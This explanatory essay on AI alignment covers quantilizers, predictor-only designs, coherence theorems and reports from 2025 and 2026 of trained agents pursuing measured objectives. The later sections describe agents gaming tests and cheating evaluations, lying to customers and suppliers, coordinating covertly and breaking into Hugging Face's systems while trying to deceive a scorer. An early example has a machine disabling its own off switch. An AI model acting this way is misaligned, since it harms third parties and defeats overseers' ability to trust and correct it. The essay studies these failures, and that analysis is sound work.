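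The objection is weak if the robot has learned the right function, since it would then be doing what people want, like the car that ignores the toddler, but much stronger if the right function was never among the candidates. Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) illustrates this with a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Suppose its candidate functions count only red paperclips or only blue ones, with equal probability, and it can make 100 of either. Guessing the colour has an expected value of 50, asking is worth 100, and being switched off is worth 0 under both functions. The machine will therefore ask about the colour and disable its off switch.

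Instead of writing one utility function, the designer of an assistance game has to supply a set of candidate functions that includes a good one, and a rule for inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. The rule has to allow for human error without treating every objection as an error. Both are also hard to implement with present methods, because a large neural network has no obvious place to put probabilities over utility functions.

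### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design called a quantilizer, which keeps the utility function but does not choose the plan with the highest score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the design. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those people might take, weighted by how likely they are to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, so with q = 0.1 it picks from the top tenth.

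The design limits harms that the utility function leaves out. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The top fraction has a total probability of q, so picking from it alone multiplies the probability of each action there by at most 1/q. The probability of every other action falls to zero. Now let c(a) be the harm an action does, which may be zero but not negative. Then

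$$E_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,E_D[c]$$

With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution. If one human plan in a million causes a disaster, the quantilizer's chance of causing one is at most 1 in 100,000 per choice, even if its utility function gives disasters the highest score. The function c appears in the proof but not in the program, so nobody has to write c.

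The earlier example, in which a reward model badly overrates one plan in a thousand and that plan's true value is −5, shows how this works.

| Fraction q | Chance of choosing a mistaken plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.1% | about 0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.18 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.22 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −5 |

A quantilizer with a moderate q gets most of the available benefit, but if q is too small, it becomes a maximiser. Best-of-n sampling is similarly limited to choosing an action at most n times as often as the original distribution does.

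The guarantee depends on how good the trusted distribution is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is safe even if nobody can identify the rotten one. It then asks where trusted distributions come from. Records of human behaviour are an obvious source for ordinary tasks. But for a task no person has ever done, such as designing a new kind of power plant, there may be no distribution that is both safe and likely to contain a good answer.

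According to MIRI, quantilizers also behave poorly when they make repeated choices. Suppose a disaster requires five steps, and people take each one a tenth of the time, so they complete the sequence once in 100,000 attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses one step at a time may take every step with certainty, because it can make each step ten times as likely. If it chooses among complete plans instead, the whole sequence can become at most ten times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to a class of multi-step problems and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

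Carey (2019) identified another condition in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* The bound limits harm, but hidden benefits may still be lost. Suppose half of the trusted actions have a hidden harm of 1,000 and the other half a hidden benefit of 1,000, so the average hidden effect is zero. If the harmful actions score better on the written function, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only those and causes a harm of 1,000 each time. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only straightforward imitation has any guarantee.

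Carey also tried the method on three simple computer tasks. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its written reward measured how far it leaned. When trained with a standard learning algorithm, the robot leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better than the standard algorithms in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was clearly better at hopping, but quantilizers were somewhat worse at the other two, a driving problem and video pinball. Of the three, the theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball.

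Quantilizing reduces the risk, noted earlier for satisficers, that the agent will build a powerful maximiser to do its job. People rarely do that, so a quantilizer based on human behaviour would rarely do it either. The design still needs a utility function good enough to rank ordinary plans, but the requirements on it are much weaker because the trusted distribution supplies the information about what to avoid.

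### Predicting without choosing

Karnofsky's tool was supposed to calculate answers and display them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a more ambitious system of this type, called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that explain the data, and the other uses them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Nothing in the system scores states of the world as better or worse. It is trained to explain data, and they argue that this training objective has a single best solution, which the system gets closer to with more computing power.

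An ordinary language model learns to imitate what people write, including their lies and their attempts to get their way. Scientist AI would instead try to explain what people write. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from the non-profit developing the system, describes this as teaching the AI the difference between "someone claimed X is true" and "X is true". For the guarded diamond, the AI would judge whether the diamond is there instead of whether someone watching the video would say so. If the method worked, it would produce something like the direct translator.

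A prediction can also influence what it predicts, as when a forecast affects an election. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system about an imaginary world in which it does not exist or has no effect. People's reactions to the answer then can't affect its accuracy, which removes the incentive behind the fatal medical advice in Yudkowsky's example.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turned the proposal into a mathematical argument. They require consequence invariance, which means that developers must never select or adjust the predictor according to what happens after people use its answers. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The researchers argue that such predictors are extremely rare among all possible ones and that nothing in the training favours them.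 They prove that, under these and other assumptions, training is unlikely to produce one.

Suppose that causing a disaster required a particular error on each of 20 questions, and a predictor made each error with a probability of 0.1. The probability of all 20 errors occurring together would be 10⁻²⁰ if they were independent, but could be as high as 0.1 if they all came from one mistaken theory. The real proof does not assume simple independence, but it relies heavily on the claim that dangerous combinations are rare.

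The theorem compares the predictor with the best inference from its data, not with the truth. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from human misuse and from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. Part of the specification problem now depends on a program that separates claims from facts, which nobody has yet written. They state what this program must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it.

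The more familiar objection is that anyone can turn a predictor into an agent. If Q(y | a) is its estimate of the probability of y after action a, a programmer can add one line:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; Q(\text{there are a million diamonds} \mid a)$$

The predictor still has no goal, but the program as a whole is a diamond maximiser. It might be more dangerous than an agent with a formal definition of diamond, because its predictions are accurate and it takes its goal in plain English. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees do not prevent people from using the predictor inside an agentic system. They would put any planning in separate code that people can inspect, and use the predictor to check each action the code proposes.

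The check compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it does nothing. If the probability of harm is 0.1 per cent without the action and 0.5 per cent with it, the natural logarithm of the odds rises by about 1.6. A guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block the action. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch, and the system allows it only if the predicted risks stay below set limits. The paper recommends using other, partly independent controls alongside the predictor.

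This works best when the agent proposes few actions. Suppose the predictor mistakenly approves one harmful plan in every thousand. An agent that keeps proposing different harmful plans has a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one approved within 5,000 attempts. The safety theorem does not cover these isolated, accidental errors, and a planner that searches hard will find them just as it finds the errors of a reward model. The designers must also decide what counts as harm. They can define it in ordinary language, which is an advantage over writing a formula, but the definition can still leave out important harms. A guardrail that checks only for injuries will approve a plan that destroys every farm, because people go hungry only later.

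### Proving that a plan is safe

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, Russell and Omohundro, proposed a family of designs that they called guaranteed safe AI. These have three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a formal specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's behaviour meets the specification within the model. In symbols, if M is the model and π the AI's policy, the verifier looks for a proof that

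$$P_M(\text{Safe} \mid \pi) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

where ε is the risk that people are willing to accept. A proof can only be about mathematical statements, so "Safe" has to be a formal property of the model's states. Someone must write down what it means for a person to come to harm, which brings back the problem of defining a cup of coffee in terms of atoms.

Specifying a limit can be much easier than specifying a goal. If the designers in the land example add the rule that at least 30 farms must remain, the maximiser builds 70 plants and welfare is about 45.8 instead of 0, close to the best possible value of 50. To set this rule, the designers only need to know roughly how much farmland people need, not the whole welfare function. But the rule protects only farms, so if the plants also use water, the maximiser may drain every river without breaking it.

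The model can be wrong even if the specification is right. Suppose a village begins 900 metres from the cannon. Using the formula without wind, a designer can prove that no shot at an elevation of 30 degrees or less will reach it, since the range at 30 degrees is 884 metres. But a tailwind that adds 5 per cent carries the shell 928 metres. A more careful designer would require a proof that holds for every wind that changes the range by up to 5 per cent, which lowers the limit to about 28.5 degrees. That protects the village from those winds, but not from a faulty charge that makes the shell leave the barrel too fast.

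This approach therefore suits systems whose surroundings engineers can already model with known margins of error. It is far less suited to an agent that talks to millions of people, because the relevant harms depend on what those people do next. The 2026 work on Scientist AI offers a different kind of assurance. Its guardrail estimates the probability of a harm described in words, so it does not need a formal definition of that harm. Its theorem is about the chance that training goes wrong and does not prove that any particular action is safe.

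### Whether capable agents must maximise

A common objection to all these designs is that a capable system won't keep to them, because a system that doesn't maximise a utility function can be exploited. The usual demonstration is a money pump.

Suppose an agent prefers a ruby to a diamond, an emerald to a ruby, and a diamond to an emerald, and will pay £1 for any exchange it prefers. It starts with a diamond and £100. A trader sells it a ruby for the diamond and £1, then an emerald for the ruby and £1, and then the original diamond for the emerald and £1. The agent now has the same diamond and £97. Because its preferences run in a circle, it keeps trading, and after 33 rounds it has the diamond and £1.

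Coherence theorems generalise this kind of reasoning. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, starts from four conditions on an agent's preferences between gambles:

1. **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
3. **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
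4. **Independence:** mixing the same third gamble, in the same proportion, into both A and B does not change which it prefers.

If all four conditions hold, there is a utility function U such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value of U. The theorem doesn't prove that capable systems meet the conditions. That claim depends on arguments like the money pump, and on the assumption that training or competition will remove any weakness a trader could exploit.

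Since U can measure anything, an agent could also assign 1 to every history in which it has obeyed the law and 0 to all others. Its preferences would be coherent, and no trader could repeatedly take its money by offering illegal bargains. To support the fear that a machine will seize resources, the theorem must be combined with a separate claim, namely that the machine's utility depends on the state of the world and that more resources would raise it.

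Completeness is the most doubtful of the four conditions. Suppose a hospital's planning system cannot rank plan A, which treats 100 patients this year, against plan B, which pays for research. It also cannot rank B against A⁻, which treats only 99 patients, although it prefers A to A⁻. If the system accepts either option whenever it cannot rank two plans, it may exchange A for B and then B for A⁻, and end up with one fewer patient treated and nothing gained.

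The system can avoid exploitation without ranking A against B. It only needs a record of its past choices and a rule against accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. If it has traded A for B, it then refuses to trade B for A⁻, which is worse than A. An observer could fit a utility function to its complete history of choices, but the same is true of any object, even a stone, and the system would still have no ranking of all the states of the world. Avoiding exploitation therefore requires some consistency over time, which is a much weaker requirement than maximising.

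### Eckersley's case against a single ranking

Some philosophers and computer scientists think gaps in an agent's preferences are desirable. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argued that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a utility function in the strict sense. He based this on proofs in population ethics that no complete ranking of possible populations can satisfy certain very plausible principles.

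One of these proofs, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four principles. With illustrative numbers for people's welfare, it runs as follows:

1. Start with 1,000 people at a very high welfare of 100. Raise them all to 101 and add a million people at 1, whose lives are just worth living. This does not make things worse, since the original people gain and the new lives are good ones.
2. Replace this very unequal population with an equal one of the same size, with everyone at 2. If the badly off group is large enough, the equal population is at least as good.
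3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This is clearly better.
4. But some population with very high welfare, which we can take to be the original 1,000, is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, including the one at 3.

The first three steps imply that the final population is better than the original, and the fourth contradicts this. Any function that gives each population a single number must break at least one of the principles. Eckersley pointed out that learning the function from human feedback does not avoid this problem. If the trained network outputs one number for each outcome, those numbers form a complete ranking, so the theorem still applies.

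Eckersley proposed two alternatives to a complete ranking of outcomes. A system could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. It would have to leave at least two of the four comparisons open, because any three would settle the fourth. Or the system could assign probabilities to the possible rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so their probabilities of being violated must add up to at least 1, and at least one must be 1/4 or more. In general, in a circle of n + 1 principles, at least one must have a probability of violation of at least 1/(n + 1). When the best action is unclear, the system might ask for supervision, do nothing, or choose at random among actions that are likely enough to be best. Eckersley compared this last rule to quantilizing, and admitted that none of the options was ideal.

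He also conjectured that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives would almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives would not, unless the others threatened a wide range of objectives. He did not prove either claim. The exception applies to the machine that is unsure of people's favourite colour, because people with an off switch threaten every objective it considers. Uncertainty therefore protects people only if it includes the possibility that they are right to interfere.

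The theorems are better evidence about what designers should do than about what they can do. A programmer who wants diamonds can write a function that counts them, and it will rank every outcome consistently without taking any of the four principles into account. Eckersley's argument applies to anyone who hopes to make such a function safe by adding everything that matters to it.

### The cost of holding back

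Even if logic does not force capable systems to maximise, developers might push them to, because maximising gets better results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limits on the amount of optimisation for this reason. Such limits weaken an agent's planning everywhere, including where planning is harmless, and the paper argues that they are unlikely to add enough safety to justify the lost performance. Outcomes are also easier to reward than conduct. A trading firm knows every evening whether its program made money, but a court may take years to decide whether the trades were legal.

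The same paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, gives a more hopeful assessment of myopic training, in which developers reward each step for its immediate result and for whether an overseer approves of it, but never for what it leads to later. For example, an agent might first write tests for a program and then write the program. If the final result affects the reward for the first step, the agent can learn to write tests that anything would pass. Under myopic training, lenient tests earn no extra reward, and the paper reports experiments in which the method prevented this kind of cheating. The overseer still has to recognise a good test, so the method relies on human judgement in place of the missing specification.

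Not all commercial pressure favours maximising. A company that gives an agent access to its bank accounts and servers has reason to want firm limits on what the agent can do, whatever the agent might earn without them. That reason is strongest when a malfunction would mainly hurt the company itself, and weaker when the harm would fall on others or when the company believes a competitor will soon release an agent without such limits.

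## How trained systems of 2025 and 2026 behave when given a measured objective

Companies now sell agents that write software, browse the web and handle money, and nobody had to write a utility function about the physical world to build them. This supports premise 6 of the 2012 argument, that useful AI does not need such a function. The agents may still pose the dangers of one, because they receive measured objectives in training and from the people who use them.

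### What the training scores measure

Developers train a frontier language model with three main kinds of score. The first measures how well the model predicts text. For each word or part of a word $x_t$ in a document, the model produces a probability based on everything before it, and training reduces the total

$$L = -\sum_t \ln P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A word the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, while a word it gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The second kind of score comes from the judgements of people or other models, often through a reward model. The third comes from programs that check answers automatically, for example by running tests on code.

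A computer can calculate all three from text and files, without taking the state of the world as input, so developers don't have to define a real-world object such as a paperclip. The automatic checks are the most like the +1 for a win at chess, because a test either passes or fails. But unlike a chess engine, an agent in training runs commands on a computer, and some of those commands may access the files or programs that determine its score.

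An OpenAI technical report of August 2026 describes two examples. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way to reach the original and copied it into its answer. Another had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular update time. The site had no setting for this, so the agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time from there. Both agents earned a reward, which makes similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI also found in a review that this kind of probing became more common during the training of one of its research models, although most of the cheating it sees is simpler, such as finding an answer on a public website.

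### Whether language models have stable goals

An agent that gets round a test in training may have learned a habit rather than a goal. The theory of maximisers applies only if the agent ranks outcomes consistently and plans how to reach the best ones.

In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for a consistent ranking in the answers of language models. They described two outcomes, asked the model which it preferred, and repeated this for many pairs. They then fitted an average utility μ and a spread σ to each outcome, so that the probability of the model choosing x over y was

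$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is better by 1 on average and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. No set of utilities would predict random or circular choices well. Mazeika and colleagues found that the formula fitted larger models better and that their choices contradicted each other less often. They concluded that value systems emerge as models grow, including some that no developer would have wanted. By their estimates, GPT-4o valued lives in some countries much more highly than lives in others.

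Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that such results depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. When they gave the model the option of answering that the lives were equally valuable, it usually chose that option. Even a perfect fit would only give a utility function in the economist's sense, and it would describe the preferences in the model's answers, which may differ from how the model behaves as an agent.

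In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested actions instead. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a text map of a grid with walls and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. A standard algorithm can find the shortest route through any such grid, so the researchers could mark each step as optimal or not.

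The model made more mistakes when the grid was larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than defaulting to certain moves. When the grid had a locked door, the model collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run.

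The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. An agent pursuing only the goal square would have ignored it, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Of the model's non-optimal moves, 75 per cent were towards the key, though some would have been by chance. In another set of grids, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up that key 67 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of these runs, compared with 76 per cent when there was no key.

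Arghal and colleagues also recovered a rough map of the grid from the network's internal activity, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map. So even a small language model can represent a goal stated in a prompt and plan towards it, but the useless key shows that other associations also influence its actions. The experiment did not test whether a model has a goal of its own that lasts from one prompt to the next. Arghal and colleagues warn that behaviour alone can mislead, since a system may fail only because it lacks the ability, and a system with other goals may behave well in a test when that is useful to it.

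### Agents told to maximise a number

If models readily adopt the goal in a prompt, it matters what they do when that goal is to maximise a number. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine business. It orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and its score is the money it has at the end. In the first version, published in early 2025, models started with $500. The most successful, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. In one, Claude mistook the daily fee for a financial crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

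In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 over a simulated year in the second version. Its instructions told it to do whatever it took to maximise its final balance, which had no term for honesty, just as the diamond maker's score had no term for farms. Andon Labs reported that the model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, lied to suppliers to get lower prices, and organised price-fixing when several models ran competing machines.

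The words "whatever it takes" could easily be read as permission for this behaviour, and Andon Labs noticed signs that the model knew it was in a simulation, where no real customer would lose a refund. In 2025, an earlier Claude model ran a real shop in Anthropic's office with instructions to make a profit, but it gave discounts to staff who asked for them, sold some goods below cost and lost money. The later model was more capable, had a blunter instruction and was dealing with simulated people, so we can't tell which of these explains the change in behaviour.

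Roland Pihlakas and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models turn into what they called runaway optimisers when the goal is one that nobody should maximise. In one type of test, the model has to keep a quantity x close to a target x*, much as a body keeps its temperature steady. In effect, the instructions describe the first of these functions, and a runaway optimiser behaves as if it had the second:

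$$U = -(x - x^*)^2 \qquad\qquad U = x$$

In other tests, models had to balance several objectives or harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it. In many runs, the model did well at first, then kept increasing one quantity and neglected the others. It usually did not recover, although some runs succeeded to the end.

These results are evidence that a model trained on human writing won't always pursue a goal with human moderation. They are weaker evidence that the network contains a hidden maximiser, because language models tend to continue patterns in the preceding text, including their own earlier actions. After a long series of increasing numbers, a larger number is a natural continuation, whether or not the model ranks outcomes by size. The experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how often newer models fail in this way.

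### When cheating decides the measurement

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran into a different problem in June when it tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software, so its estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored the cheating.

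| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code containing the expected answer.

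The estimates can be so far apart because they depend on how METR counts cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30 per cent and a time horizon shorter than 16 hours. Counting it as success gives a rate of 70 per cent and a longer horizon. Discarding the four attempts gives a rate of 50 per cent, but based on only six results.

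According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest of three estimates puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR considered none of them robust and used other test scores and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

The model misbehaved openly, which somewhat reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. It needed OpenAI's approval to publish these findings, but said that the company's review had not changed METR's conclusions.

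### The Hugging Face incident

The following month, agents trying to pass a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models with a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to break into test software through a specified weakness and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work alone, without internet access.

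The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible because the target program can't be broken into through the specified weakness. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident. Stuck agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The attacking agents used passwords and other credentials that people had left exposed online, then exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data.

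Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they inferred that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. They spent much of their later work trying to deceive this scorer. They tried to replace the target software with an easier version, alter their own records and find out how the scoring worked.

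METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scorer rather than steal answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the answers, naming attempts to look up solutions as a primary cause. Fortune (2026) had given a similar explanation in July. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote a summary with the same title as METR's report. It says that learning about the scorer was the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning, but that some agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks or for shared computers and credentials.

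METR's conclusion depends on over a thousand very long transcripts. Its three investigators could not read them in full, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although that model had accounted for about 5 per cent of the activity in the incident. The investigators found that the model often accepted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

The agents were trying to deceive a scorer that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the one it already had. OpenAI says the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

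### Real harm from an abstract score

The objective in ExploitGym was almost as formal as checkmate. A program compared two strings of characters, neither of which referred to Hugging Face or anything else of value in the world. Agents working towards this objective still broke into a real company's computers. This is a small real example of the danger that the proof-seeking machine illustrated. It is also strong evidence against the reassuring part of the 2012 argument, because the break-in happened even though nobody had solved the problem of writing a function about real objects.

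The agents' behaviour also resembles that of the machine whose goal was only ten diamonds. They already had the flag but kept working because they believed something could still go wrong. The damage came partly from a false belief about how they would be scored, and they would have stopped at once if they had understood the scorer better.

However, some details don't fit an agent that simply maximises its own score. Agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but would give the others useful information. Many believed the scorer would fail them anyway, so the sacrifice was small, but the experiments still did nothing for their own scores. Others took on goals from messages. One agent hesitated because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". According to *Math for AI safety*, the goal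 of hacking the site came from another AI agent, not from a human.

A few agents refused to take part and described the attack as unethical. A program that ranked actions only by their effect on its score would have had no reason to do that. The behaviour looks more like a mixture of learned tendencies, such as persistence, cooperation with other agents and close attention to how tests are marked. Under these conditions, those tendencies led agents to pursue an objective with determination, without a written utility function.

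The incident also bears on the objection that a trained network may never form plans about reward. Many of these agents wrote explicit plans to influence a scorer they imagined was grading a test. This does not show that the same models would plan to seize control of their rewards in ordinary use. The agents' attempts to falsify records were nearly always aimed at the automated scorer, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

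### Other explanations

Another possible explanation is that this was mainly a failure of containment. The agents could reach the internet only because the software around them had flaws, and OpenAI had not applied the protections it gives its customers. OpenAI later found that its normal instructions and surrounding software can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during the same test. It also estimates that if its monitoring of agents' written reasoning had been running, staff would have been alerted more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI produced both figures itself, after it knew what to look for.

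Better containment would probably have prevented this attack, but it would not have changed why the agents tried to leave their test environment. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who say that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

The design of the test explains more of this behaviour than careless instructions do. The instructions clearly told the agents to use only the specified weakness, and many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that they were going beyond the task. But an honest attempt at an impossible task scores 0, and so does giving up, so any chance of getting away with cheating has a higher expected score.

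OpenAI now plans to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping. Suppose an agent scores 0.3 for stopping and 1 for a successful answer, and cheating works 20 per cent of the time. The expected score from cheating is 0.2, so an agent maximising its score would stop. But it would also stop on a difficult task that it had a 20 per cent chance of solving honestly. To avoid this, the developers would have to reward stopping only on tasks that really are impossible. They would need to identify those tasks, and a task may be solvable even if no model has solved it.

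Imitation may also explain some of what the agents did, since language models learn from text that includes many accounts of hackers and their methods. But imitation alone doesn't explain why OpenAI found that probing of computer systems increased during reinforcement learning, which rewarded results rather than resemblance to human text. OpenAI attributes the unauthorised messages to having trained models to work together through an official tool. It believes the models extended this behaviour to situations where the tool was missing.

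It is also hard to say how typical such behaviour is. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. But few agents had the chance to join, because most never found the messages. Of the 533 that had been reading or writing them for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent took part. We can infer little from either figure about ordinary use, where the tasks are rarely about hacking, the safeguards are on and agents usually have far less time to work.

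Other companies have reported similar cases. The Decoder reports that METR had recorded dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic's agents had also escaped test environments to cheat on tasks. METR (2026) rates such incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its permitted limits and what it did to hide this. A list of incidents doesn't show how often agents misbehave, because it leaves out the uses in which nothing went wrong and the misbehaviour that nobody noticed.

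In its technical report, OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident an outlier that required several unusual conditions at once, but in its public summary it calls the incident a "warning shot". In June, before the attack, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It thought limited capability was the main thing preventing current models from causing a catastrophic loss of control, and it expected their alignment to matter more as they became more capable.
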